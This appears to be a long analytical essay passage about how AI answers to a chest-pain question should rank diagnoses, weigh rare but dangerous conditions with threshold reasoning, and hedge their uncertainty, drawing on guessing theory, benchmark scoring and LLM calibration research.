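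Skipper's new formula also fixes a problem with questions whose answers are all equally likely. With a fair coin, Dorst and Mandelkern's formula gives "heads" and "heads or tails" equal value at $J = 4$. With a fair die, the same $J$ makes a list of four numbers better than a list of any other length. Skipper thinks that someone who is neutral between caution and boldness should be indifferent between shorter and longer lists in both cases, and under his formula that happens when $J = e$ (about 2.72).

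Skipper's formula has a cut-off that looks arbitrary. In a race where Ajax has a 50% chance, Benji 26% and Cody 24%, no value of $J$ makes "Ajax or Benji" the best guess. If Benji had 30% and Cody 20%, some values would. The change comes when Benji's chance is about 27.4%. Skipper replies that the cut-off follows from the formula and wasn't added separately, and that it is odd anyway to name one of two nearly equal horses and omit the other. Dorst and Mandelkern notice the same oddness, but they think people only tend to avoid such guesses and don't rule them out.

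They also regard some dependence on remote possibilities as a strength. If we replaced Stanford and NYU with 32 schools at about 1% each, Yale and Harvard would stand out as the two favourites, and people might well be more inclined to name both. For diagnoses, though, Skipper's argument is stronger. The number of remote causes depends on how finely a textbook divides them, and a chatbot shouldn't give a longer answer because it drew on a review that lists fifty causes rather than ten. The dispute changes little in the chest-pain case, since under either formula every length is best for some $J$, and naming all six is best only for someone who cares almost nothing about informativeness.

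### Better evidence instead of a longer list

Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, don't use $J$. They call a guess permissible if no other guess is better in one respect, accuracy or specificity, without being worse in the other. When no two possibilities are equally probable, the permissible guesses are exactly the filtered lists. Their account doesn't select a best length, but a guesser can look at how much accuracy changes with each cause added or removed. In the chest-pain case, the second cause adds 25 percentage points, the third 15, the fourth 9, the fifth 5 and the last 1. Anyone who stops has to decide which of those gains is too small to justify adding another cause.

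Their more useful point is that a permissible guess can still be poor. If five horses have chances of 19% to 21%, the best list of two is right only 42% of the time, and no formula for choosing the list's length will help. If the favourite has a 90% chance and the next horse 4%, a list of two is right 94% of the time. Better guesses come from better information, and sometimes from thinking harder. For example, someone who has no idea how many piano tuners work in Chicago can estimate the number of households, pianos and tunings and multiply.

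The earlier variation on the chest-pain case, in which pressing a sore spot reproduces the pain, shows how this works for diagnoses. Strain now ranks above embolism, and the best list of two covers 83% of the probability instead of 70%. The best list of three covers 91% instead of 85%, and the lists of four and five also improve. Linnemann and Azhar would call this strictly better, because every list short of the complete one is more accurate at the same length. Without the finding, a writer would have to add a third cause to improve the list of two by about as much.

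### What readers infer from a list

Quillien and colleagues propose that a guess often works as a summary of the speaker's beliefs rather than a bet on the truth. Someone who says "red or green" compresses a set of probabilities into three words, and the listener tries to reconstruct the probabilities. In their model, the listener assumes that everything on the list is equally likely, and more likely than anything left off. A good guess leads the listener to probabilities close to the speaker's.

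They tested this with boxes of twelve balls in up to four colours. Participants saw a box and guessed the colour of a ball drawn at random, naming as many colours as they liked. Among the 64 people whose answers counted, 98% of guesses were filtered, compared with an expected 41% for someone choosing at random. When one colour had nine of the twelve balls, nearly everybody named it alone. When there were equal numbers of each colour, most people named all four, and this was the only kind of box for which naming everything was the most common choice.

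In *Experimenting With Guesses*, Quillien (2025) compares the two theories' predictions for a box with five balls of one colour, three each of two others and one of the last. The trade-off theory predicts mostly two-colour guesses, while the summary theory predicts one colour or three. People mostly named one or three. Naming two would have suggested a difference between two colours that were equally common. Across all the boxes, the summary model's predictions matched the overall pattern of guesses more closely (a correlation of 0.96, against 0.93 for the trade-off model). When Quillien and colleagues fitted each person separately, however, the trade-off model fitted clearly better for 27 people and the summary model for 15. Some of those 27 always named a single colour, perhaps because a longer guess took more clicks. The experiment supports both theories over the idea that people simply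 maximise their chance of being right, but it doesn't decide between them.

For the chest pain, they lead to much the same advice. Suppose a reader takes each named cause to be four times as likely as each unnamed one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the reader's reconstructed probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero when they match. Naming embolism alone gives a divergence of 0.17, adding strain lowers it to 0.11, and adding pneumonia raises it to 0.13. Naming all six causes gives 0.39, the worst result of any filtered list. The reader of that list would put embolism and dissection both at 17%, though their true probabilities are 45% and 1%.

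Such a list can mislead even when every item on it is correct. On the same assumption, someone who reads B's fifteen causes would give each about 7%. In another experiment by Quillien and colleagues, 36 participants read a guess and judged which of two boxes the guesser was looking at. They drew strong conclusions even from guesses that named all four colours, which would be right for any box. People evidently treat an exhaustive list as information about the odds.

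The order of the list could correct this, but both theories leave it out. Dorst and Mandelkern assume that "Yale or Harvard" and "Harvard or Yale" are equally good, and Quillien and colleagues ignore order to keep their model simple. The six causes can be listed in 720 orders, all with the same value under every formula above. Readers probably assume that the first item is the most likely, at least when nothing tells them otherwise. If so, B hides the ranking and also wrongly suggests that lupus is the most likely cause.

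Sorting by likelihood also makes the length of a list matter less, because a reader who stops early has still seen the most likely causes. In a sorted version of B, the first three causes cover 85% of the probability. In B as written, the first three are lupus, pneumonia and pancreatitis, which together cover about 15%. The first eight cover only 41%, and the clot is ninth.

A writer who knows the ranking can sort the list by likelihood without dropping any names. But people who judge finished lists may not reward the sorting. When Quillien and colleagues asked participants to rate guesses instead of composing their own, about half gave ratings that followed little besides the probability of being right. Those participants gave their highest ratings to the guess that named every colour.

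## Unlikely but dangerous possibilities in differential diagnosis

In the chest-pain case, a list sorted by likelihood puts aortic dissection last, and a writer who stopped at 90% or even 99% would leave it out. Answer A includes it and omits two more likely causes. Theories of guessing can't justify this choice, because they treat omitting a tear in the aorta as no worse than omitting a pulled muscle, though it is far worse for the patient. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* points out that the most probable disease may hardly matter to the outcome, while missing a severe but less likely one can have grave consequences. Doctors call such conditions must-not-miss diagnoses.

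### When a 1% chance is worth checking

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should test for it or treat it. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should do neither. Above the higher "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result. The thresholds depend on how reliable and risky the test is, and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

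A simplified version is enough for dissection. Suppose that missing it costs the patient 100 units more than finding it promptly, that checking costs 0.5 units in money, time and radiation, and that the check never fails. At a probability of 1%, the expected loss from not checking is 0.01 × 100, or 1 unit. That is twice the cost of checking, so the check is worthwhile. More generally, it is worthwhile when

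$$p \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the probability of the disease, $L$ the loss that checking would prevent and $c$ the cost of checking. Here the threshold is 0.5/100, or 0.5%.

The same calculation explains why A can leave out pericarditis, which is nine times as likely as dissection. If missing it for a few days causes a loss of 2 units, the expected loss is only 0.18. But A should probably have named pneumothorax too. At a probability of 5%, its expected loss matches that of dissection even if missing it causes a loss of only 20 units, and a collapsed lung can become an emergency.

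The threshold depends heavily on $L$. *Decision analytical modelling of strategies for investigating suspected acute aortic syndrome* (Thokala, Goodacre and colleagues, 2024) covers dissection and closely related emergencies. In its model, 80% of patients with the more common type survive for two months if doctors find it promptly, compared with 50% if doctors miss it. If a death counts as 100 units, finding the disease saves 30 units on average. The threshold then rises to about 1.7%, so a 1% chance no longer justifies a check with a burden of 0.5 units.

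Published thresholds for dissection are much lower than either of these. *A decision analysis to determine a testing threshold for computed tomographic angiography* (2013) found that this scan, which shows the arteries, was better than no testing when the probability of dissection was above 0.03%. It advises against scanning patients without high-risk features, even though about 0.05% of emergency patients with suggestive symptoms have a dissection. A blood test called D-dimer helps to explain this advice. The blood test is worth doing from 0.013% upwards, while going straight to the scan is better only above 0.6%. These figures vary considerably with the patient's age. A threshold always compares two particular options, so a possibility can be likely enough to justify a blood test but not a scan.

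Thokala and colleagues modelled wider checking for acute aortic syndrome at a typical British hospital, which sees 3,281 patients a year with symptoms that could come from it. Of these, 0.26%, or eight or nine people, have it. One rule they modelled gives a point each for high-risk conditions, pain and examination findings. Patients with two or more points get a scan, and patients with one point get a scan only if their D-dimer is raised. The person with chest pain has at least one point because the pain began suddenly, so the next step would probably be the blood test. The rule catches about 93% of cases. The model estimates that a hospital using it would do roughly 1,080 scans a year to find eight patients, compared with 298 scans now. Thokala and colleagues judged the rule cost-effective but doubted that hospitals could deliver so many scans.

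Leaving dissection off the list also carries risks. Jansen Klomp, Brandon Bravo Bruinsma and colleagues (2016), in *Clinical recognition of acute aortic dissections*, reviewed 200 patients with dissections at a Dutch hospital. For 62 of them, the doctors' first differential hadn't included dissection. Among patients with the type that usually needs surgery, the median wait for an operation was 10.1 hours when dissection was missing from the list and 1.8 hours when it was included. Patients whose doctors hadn't listed it also had more imaging tests, not fewer (2.3 against 1.8).

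Deaths in hospital were similar, at 27.3% and 24.2%. This is only weak reassurance, because the study could include only patients whose dissection was eventually found, and 62 patients are too few to reveal a moderate difference in survival.

### Naming the danger and the response

"It could be dangerous" would excuse most of answer B. Pancreatitis, tuberculosis, heart failure and sickle cell crisis can all kill. The threshold approach gives no protection against this excuse if a writer may choose any value for the loss, because a large enough imagined loss justifies checking for anything. With the numbers fixed, most of B's extras fail. Suppose each of its nine remote causes has a probability of 0.01% and a loss of 100. Ignoring all nine then has an expected loss of 0.09 units, while checking for them at 0.5 each costs 4.5. (Heart attack is a special case, since only the invented figures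 make it remote.)

Naming a disease has far fewer downsides than scanning for it, so a disease can be worth mentioning even when it is too unlikely to scan for. But a mention still has downsides. Some readers will ask their doctor for tests, and B's fifteen explanations make the advice to go to hospital easy to miss.

A writer who includes an unlikely condition because of its danger should therefore name the harm and what someone would do about it. Dissection meets this standard. Doctors treat a clot in the lung with anticoagulants, drugs that hinder clotting, and Jansen Klomp and colleagues warn that mistakenly giving these drugs to a patient with a dissection can cause fatal bleeding. Their warning concerns dissections that look like heart attacks or strokes, but the hazard is the same when doctors suspect a clot in the lung, so a 1% chance of dissection affects how they should treat a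 clot that is 45% likely.

Answer A only half meets the standard because it tells the reader that the doctors must check for a tear but not why. A better sentence would be "A tear in the aorta is unlikely, but blood thinners could make it fatal, so the doctors should consider it before treating a clot." It's hard to write a similar sentence about asbestosis, a slow disease caused by breathing asbestos dust, because considering it wouldn't change what the doctors do tonight.

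An answer should mention a dangerous condition only if the condition is likely enough, given the harm it could cause. Stating the danger and how to respond isn't sufficient. "Lupus can damage the kidneys, so ask for an antibody test" does both, but nothing in this person's message points to lupus.

Safari, Mohamed and He (2026), in *Axioms of Diagnostic Urgency*, try to define precisely how dangerous a disease is. Their measure has four components: how bad the outcome is if doctors miss the disease, how likely the damage is to be permanent, how much harm timely treatment prevents, and how fast treatment loses its effect. They deliberately leave out probability and multiply by it afterwards. They prove that any measure satisfying their axioms ranks diseases by a sum of four scores, one for each component. In their worked version, the score for time is $1/(1+h)$, where $h$ is the number of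 hours in which treatment loses half its effectiveness. A disease scores 0.33 if $h$ is 2 and 0.02 if $h$ is 48. Across emergency conditions, the total correlated at 0.68 with deaths in hospital, though nobody has yet tested it as a rule for treating patients.

Adding the components still gives points for severity and permanence to a fatal disease that no treatment can help. Under the simple threshold rule, the only reason to check for that disease would be whatever the patient gains by knowing, because there is no preventable loss. The threshold rule seems the better guide for a message to a frightened person.

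### Acting while the diagnosis is open

The threshold approach also separates being sure of a diagnosis from being sure what to do. Suppose no test exists. Treating a patient who has the disease brings a benefit $B$, and treating one who doesn't have it does harm $H$. Treatment is then worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

which is the simplest form of the model, as set out in *The threshold model revisited*. If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 20%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two contrasting cases. Doctors may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly. Before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung, they want to be nearly certain.

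An imperfect test splits this single threshold into two, as *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains. Let $Se$ be the share of sick patients the test detects and $Sp$ the share of healthy ones it clears. If the test itself is free and harmless, the two thresholds, expressed as odds, are

$$\frac{H}{B}\times\frac{1-Sp}{Se} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{H}{B}\times\frac{Sp}{1-Se}$$

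If the benefit of treatment is four times its harm, a test that detects 95% of cases and clears 90% of healthy patients is worth using when the probability of disease is between about 2.6% and 82%. With these invented values, a 45% chance of embolism would justify treatment if there were no test, but since there is one, doctors should test first. Real tests often give a graded result rather than a yes or no. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that ignoring this leads doctors to test too little.

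For the person at home, going to hospital takes the place of the test. The trip makes sense for an embolism, a pneumothorax or a dissection, which together have a probability of 51%, and for many cases of pneumonia, so the reason to go doesn't depend on any one diagnosis being right. Answer A can therefore be firm about going today even though it gives its leading diagnosis a probability below 50%. Answer D's uncertainty about the cause is reasonable, but it makes the advice uncertain too.

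### What long lists do for clinicians

A long list can help a reader who can investigate it. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021), 90 advanced medical students diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. Some students received an alphabetical list of 17 possible diagnoses. This list was about as long as B, and its order was about as uninformative. It contained the correct diagnosis for only half of their cases. A control group gave just a final diagnosis, and another group had to write down and rank their own ideas without a list.

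| Condition | Correct final diagnosis | Mean confidence (10–100) | Tests ordered | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list, no prompt | 49% | 59 | 24.1 | 2 min 59 s |
| Prompt to write and rank ideas | 53% | 65 | 22.0 | 3 min 28 s |
| List with the correct diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 23.1 | 3 min 52 s |
| List without it | 43% | 68 | 23.4 | 4 min 20 s |

The list helped considerably when it contained the answer. When it didn't, the students were slightly less accurate than the control group, though that difference could easily be chance. They were still more confident than the control group, apparently because a broad list can make people feel they have considered everything.

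The lists that students wrote themselves were short, and their length had no clear relation to accuracy. They averaged 3.5 diagnoses in correctly solved cases and 4.0 in the others, but this difference disappeared in the statistical models.

The experiment found no sign that long lists cause needless testing, but it was very unlikely to find one because the students could order tests freely and ordered more than 20 of the 30 available in every condition. AHRQ reports that clinicians who believe medicine involves little uncertainty tend to overtest and overtreat, so that belief may encourage overtesting more than long lists do.

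Doctors may write even less than students. In one of the experiments in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, physicians recorded an average of 1.27 differential diagnoses. Software can easily supply more, and *Effects of Combinational Use of Additional Differential Diagnostic Generators* found that adding another program's top ten made a list about 10% more likely to contain the correct diagnosis. Together with the checklist result, this is a reasonable argument for giving doctors broad lists. That argument is weaker for the person with chest pain, who can't order an X-ray to find out which of B's fifteen causes is right.

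### How benchmarks score a differential

The most common score is top-k accuracy, which counts a case as a success if the correct diagnosis is among the first $k$ entries. With the invented probabilities, A would succeed at top-5 in 86% of such cases. B would succeed in only 40%, because its first five entries include just two plausible causes, but sorting it by likelihood would raise that to 99%. Top-5 accuracy therefore rewards sorting, but it also rewards filling all five places, however clear the case is. It would also penalize A more for omitting muscle strain (25 percentage points) than for omitting dissection (one point), although dissection is far more dangerous.

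In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) report top-k accuracy and a second score, which is the total confidence a model places on matching diagnoses minus the confidence it places on the rest. This score penalises padding, but it can encourage an answer like C. If only the true cause counted as a match, a model that honestly reported the six chest-pain probabilities would average about −0.40, while one that put all its confidence on embolism would average −0.10. Chiu and colleagues also give credit for accepted alternatives, which reduces this effect.

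Other benchmarks compare the whole list with a reference list. Recall is the share of the reference diagnoses that the model found, precision is the share of the model's entries that match, and F1 combines the two. *Beyond English Benchmarks* (de Pinho Souza, Melo and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 2,892 Brazilian case reports in Portuguese and English. For differentials, recall over the first five entries (Recall@5) was about 0.8, while F1@5 was between 0.20 and 0.27.

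If those averages described a typical case, only about 15% of entries would match. But the gap may exaggerate the problem, because recall was measured against "any" reference differential and so probably counts a case as a success when a single entry matches. The two best models listed the correct final diagnosis among their first five entries in about 45% of cases. De Pinho Souza and colleagues conclude that models can recall the right diagnosis but can't prioritise. F1 can't establish that, because it ignores the order of the entries.

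Their test of recommended examinations shows that F1 may do little to discourage long lists. The reference lists averaged 6.6 examinations. Sabiá-4, a Brazilian model, proposed 19.1 and OpenAI's o3-mini proposed 5.6, yet both scored about 0.08. A separate table in the same work has lower scores, and there the longer lists score higher, at 0.044 compared with 0.019 in Portuguese.

OncoRounds, a benchmark from July 2026, has an explicit penalty for padding. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, used it to test 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. A panel of five copies of a language model marks each entry in a differential as correct (1 point), partly correct (0.5) or incorrect (0). If the reference has $N$ diagnoses, only the best $N$ entries count. The scoring then deducts one point for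 each entry beyond 10 or $2N$, whichever is larger. With five reference diagnoses, this gives:

| Entries listed | Fully correct entries | Deduction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 60% |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 12 | 5 | 2 | 60% |
| 15 | 5 | 5 | 0% |

A list of ten with five wrong entries gets full marks, because wrong entries aren't penalized. A list as long as B gets zero even if it contains every reference diagnosis. A model trained on this score would have a clear incentive to write exactly ten entries, whether the case was obvious or obscure. The order of the entries doesn't affect the score.

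The 32 models averaged 66.6% for the main diagnosis and 43.6% for differentials, which were every model's weakest part. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, since the main diagnosis is a single target and the differentials are several. Models could list ten differentials without penalty, so excess breadth probably doesn't explain the low score. More often, the models failed to match what the specialists had listed. Braitsch and colleagues caution that differentials are the most subjective part of the benchmark, so some of those mismatches may have been reasonable alternatives.

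They also used a language model to look for errors in the written reasoning of 17 models. One category of error was "over-differentiating", meaning very broad lists with no ranking. The most common errors were the opposite kind, such as ending the search after one plausible explanation. The same reviewing model gave the reasoning 89% of the available marks for the breadth and prioritisation of its differentials. The 89% covers fewer models and a different text from the 43.6%, but it suggests that how good a differential looks can depend heavily on how it is scored.

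Safety is also a reason to tolerate some excess. Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, cite an earlier test of 31 models in which up to 22.2% of cases had potential for severe harm, and 76.6% of that harm came from omissions. The omissions included warning signs and treatment steps as well as diagnoses, so the figure doesn't show how much harm short differentials cause. Their own experiment suggests that a differential can sometimes be made more complete without being made longer. Every answer had to contain one main diagnosis and four alternatives, and the differentials became more complete when groups of models reviewed one another's answers and a chair combined them. A fixed length prevents padding, but it also forces a model to find four alternatives when the case may support only one.

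### Breadth judged without hindsight

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo's *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model*, first issued in September 2026, scores differentials from 1 to 5 without counting entries. An answer gets 1 if it misses a critical diagnosis or a "dangerous mimic" despite the available evidence, and 2 if it includes a relevant diagnosis but badly misorders the list or omits an important alternative. A 4 requires a prioritised, "breadth-appropriate" differential, and a 5 also requires the findings that distinguish the candidates and proper attention to dangerous mimics. For each case, clinicians decide in advance which alternatives are acceptable and which mimics are dangerous.

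Other parts of the rubric deal with common ways to collect points. Naming several possible routes to care earns no credit by itself. A confirmed safety-critical error gets a separate flag that high marks elsewhere can't cancel, whereas in the usual weighted sum they can offset the error.

B would probably get 2 for its order. A might get 3, since it ranks its causes but gives no evidence for the ranking, or 2 if the clinicians had marked pneumothorax as an important alternative. A sorted version of B is harder to score because the rubric doesn't define "breadth-appropriate". The threshold approach could define it by including an entry if it is likely enough to matter, or if checking for it would prevent enough harm given its probability. Clinicians would still have to estimate the probabilities and harms for each case. Jiang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether different raters give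 the same scores.

The rubric also requires graders to judge a differential on the evidence available when the model wrote it. Benchmarks often don't. In the Brazilian study, for example, the reference differentials came from a language model that had access to the full case. Suppose the person with chest pain turns out to have a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). A grader who knows this will be tempted to mark A down for missing it and praise B for including it. But A's omission was a mistake only if a 5% chance of pneumothorax was worth mentioning beforehand. If it was, omitting it would have been just as much a mistake if the cause had been a pulled muscle.

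## Calibrated hedging and hedging that says nothing

If doctors tell a thousand patients that they each have a 5% chance of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and about fifty turn out to have it, the estimate was sound. One patient's result can't show this, because the estimate allows for either outcome. We can test hedges similarly, by collecting the claims that a speaker hedged in the same way and counting how many proved true.

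### Calibration and resolution

A speaker is calibrated if, at each confidence level they use, the share of their claims that prove true matches that level. For example, 70% of the claims they make with 70% confidence should prove true.

Calibration alone doesn't make hedging useful. Suppose two people each judge 100 claims, half of which are true. One says "50%" every time. The other says "90%" for fifty of the claims, 45 of which are true, and "10%" for the other fifty, 5 of which are true. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second person's estimates help anyone decide which claims to act on.

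What the 50% speaker lacks is resolution, which measures how far the share of true claims at each confidence level lies from the overall share. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, reflects both qualities:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i-y_i)^2$$

Here $q_i$ is the stated confidence in claim $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. The 50% speaker is off by 0.5 every time and scores 0.25. The other speaker is off by 0.1 nine times in ten and by 0.9 once in ten, for a score of $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.09$.

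Now group the claims by stated confidence, with $n_k$ claims at level $q_k$, and let $\bar y_k$ be the share of them that are true and $\bar y$ the share of all claims that are true. The score then splits into three parts:

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(q_k-\bar y_k)^2\;-\;\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2\;+\;\bar y(1-\bar y)$$

The left-hand sum is the calibration error and the middle one is the resolution. The last term depends only on the share of claims that are true, and is 0.25 when that share is half.

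| Speaker | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 90% or 10%, and is right at those rates | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Says 99% or 1% about the same claims | 0.008 | 0.16 | 0.098 |
| Says 10% where 90% is right, and 90% where 10% is right | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.73 |

A hedge needs to separate true claims from false ones and express an accurate level of confidence. The speaker in the bottom row does the first perfectly well, but misleads anyone who takes the numbers literally.

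A list of causes can fail in the same way as the 50% speaker. Someone who gives each of the six causes of the chest pain a one-in-six chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the six is the true cause. But over many such patients their score is 0.139, which is worse than the 0.117 for someone who gives the six probabilities we have assumed. Answer B similarly uses "can" for every cause on its list. A disclaimer that appears on every answer also has no resolution, even if it is true.

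The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a claim has probability $p$ of being true and the speaker states $q$, the expected score is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is lowest when $q = p$. A measure with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Answer C's flat "this is a pulmonary embolism" has an expected score of 0.55, while an honest 45% would score about 0.25 on average.

### Confidence words, vaguer claims and added alternatives

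Someone who suspects a clot but isn't sure can hedge in several ways. "It may well be a clot" keeps the specific claim but expresses less confidence in it. "Something is wrong in or around your lungs" is vaguer. It is true if the cause is a clot, pneumonia or pneumothorax, so its probability is 65%. "It's a clot, a strained muscle or pneumonia" adds alternatives and has a probability of 85%.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, develop a way to express uncertainty by making vaguer claims. They treat a claim as a commitment to a set of possible worlds. A vaguer claim allows a larger set, and declining to answer is the extreme case because it allows every possible world. They prefer vaguer claims partly because words such as "likely" have no agreed numerical meaning.

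One method samples many answers from a model, groups them by meaning and starts with the most frequent. It then adds other answers step by step, and at each step a language model writes a claim that covers all the answers included so far. The method uses a separate batch of questions to work out how vague the claims must be for a chosen share of them to be true.

The sets don't always grow in order of probability. If a model usually dates Brexit to 2020, the method tends to add 2019 next, even if the model gave 2016 more often than 2019, because one claim can cover neighbouring years more easily. The resulting claim therefore differs from a list filtered by probability. Similarly, "something is wrong in or around your lungs" includes pneumothorax at 5% but not muscle strain at 25%. Vaguer claims depend on the categories a language happens to have, and these may leave out a likely cause.

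With this approach, a small model was more accurate than GPT-4o on a difficult set of factual questions. But the scoring deliberately didn't penalise general answers, so at least part of the gain probably came from giving less specific answers.

These hedges would score very differently under a rubric. For the criterion "names pulmonary embolism", "it may well be a clot" earns the same credit as "it's a clot", while the vaguer claim earns nothing. A hedge that adds alternatives keeps that credit and may earn more, so scoring for coverage favours it.

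### Hedges and wrong answers

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) examined how models hedge when nobody asks them to. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models. Each question had a complete version and an underspecified one that didn't name its subject. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters coded the wording of each answer as hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally" or a plain statement) or assertive ("definitely").

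The models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, but they hedged even fewer of their right ones (11.1%), so the hedges did carry some information. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones.

Sadi and colleagues summarise this separation with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has more hedged wording than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. Hedges placed at random would give 0.5, and perfectly placed ones would give 1. The models' wording gave 0.56. About 70% of such pairs tie, nearly always because neither answer has a hedge.

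The hedges barely improve a reader's predictions of which answers are wrong, as measured by the Brier score, where lower is better. About 44% of attempted answers were wrong. A reader who ignored the wording and gave every answer a 44% chance of being wrong would score 0.247. A reader who knew the error rate for each group, and gave hedged answers a 64% chance and the rest 40%, would score 0.239.

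The underspecified questions should have prompted more caution. Of the models' responses to them, 33.7% were requests for the missing information and the rest were answers. The error rate rose from 39.1% on the complete versions to 52.0% on the underspecified ones, but the share of wrong answers that included a hedge went from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference that could be chance. Only 27 of 471 answers (5.7%) included a stated assumption or a note that something was missing.

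The 75.3% probably overstates how often the wrong answers lacked a hedge, because answers that said "likely" were counted as having "no hedge". Answer A, which says "likeliest", might well have been counted the same way. The instructions to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged the models from hedging. The raters agreed only moderately about the wording at first, but agreed completely after rereading the definitions and scoring it again.

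Telling a model to hedge when it is uncertain helps somewhat. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had people rate how much confidence various expressions convey, then trained a small model to turn wording into a confidence score. They measured calibration by expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. A speaker who always says 50% and is right half the time would have an error of zero, so they also report AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the instruction reduced GPT-5-mini's error from 0.48 to 0.34 and raised its AUROC from 0.76 to 0.81. On an easier set, NQ-Open, the AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.60. The AUROC figures count a refusal to answer as zero confidence,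 so they reflect refusals as well as wording.

Models sometimes place their hedges well but use too few of them. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) examines claims that models present as true "as far as I know". Claims with weaker wording were correct less often, as they should be, but a Qwen model used no hedge words in 67% of its answers, and a Llama model used none in 29%.

### Hedges and internal confidence

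A model may fail to hedge a wrong answer because its internal confidence is high. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, distinguish factual calibration, in which stated confidence matches accuracy, from faithful calibration, in which stated confidence matches the model's internal confidence. Researchers usually estimate internal confidence by asking the model the same question repeatedly and measuring how often its answers agree. Suppose a model attributes a patient's symptoms to a clot in nine out of ten attempts, though only 45% of such patients have one. "Almost certainly a clot" would match the model's internal confidence but mislead the patient.

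Even faithful hedging seems hard for current models. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, considered the possibility that models use hedge words consistently, but not as people do. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was 80% sure, a reader could learn what the word meant. They calculated the average internal confidence behind each expression for 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

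Liu and Cohan found no reliable match between hedging expressions and levels of confidence. Within one set of questions, different expressions went with much the same confidence, and the confidence behind a given expression shifted from one set to another. Most models ranked the expressions in a fairly stable order, but much of that stability came from counting the absence of a hedge as an expression. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between rankings on different sets was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 0.86 to 0.39, though for the small Qwen3-1.7B it didn't fall at all. For most of these models, then, the presence of a hedge is informative, but the choice between "possibly" and "probably" adds much less.

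Miscalibrated hedging could be a failure to estimate confidence or a failure to put it into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) isolated the wording by giving nine models the probabilities, in the form of simulated predictions about floods, cancer and other events. The models chose from seven phrases for likelihood, running from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and used a separate scale, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain", for how firm the prediction was. They usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same prediction again, but their choices often put predictions in the wrong order, especially on the scale for firmness. Supplying summary figures instead of raw samples didn't solve the problem. Most of the models were small, although GPT-5.4 was among them.

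Readers also interpret the same hedge differently, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents the confidence a sentence conveys as a spread of values rather than a single number. The system estimates that spread and shifts its average to match past accuracy. It then looks up expressions that convey the corrected level and has a language model rewrite the answer. This improved calibration by up to 58% on questions like those used for the correction.

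Such rewriting is limited because it moves all answers along one smooth curve, so two answers that sounded equally sure before will still sound equally sure afterwards. If the original wording barely separates right answers from wrong ones, as in *Wrong with Confidence*, correcting it brings every answer close to the same middling confidence, like that of the 50% speaker. Improving resolution requires a better signal, such as the agreement between repeated answers, which the system can also use from the start.

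Liu and colleagues train models directly to attach a confidence score to each sentence. The reward depends mainly on how well the scores match the agreement between repeated answers, but also on accuracy and factual calibration. The model also predicts how faithful its scores are, and training gives more weight to good answers with accurate predictions. This improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. Afterwards, another model turns the scores into hedges suited to the reader.

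### Too few hedges or too many

Training a model to hedge can make it hedge too much. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) reports that its fine-tuned models' answers matched their internal confidence better overall. But the largest losses came on questions where the model had been highly confident, and its answers there were no longer decisive enough.

Misplaced hedges can do more harm than well-placed ones prevent. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a system hedged some of its own turns in a shared task, and 69% of the turns it hedged were errors. People's acceptance of those errors fell from 57% to 41%, as intended, but their acceptance of correct turns that it had hedged fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of errors it had failed to hedge rose from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the absence of a hedge as reassurance.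 None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment only suggests that the problem exists.

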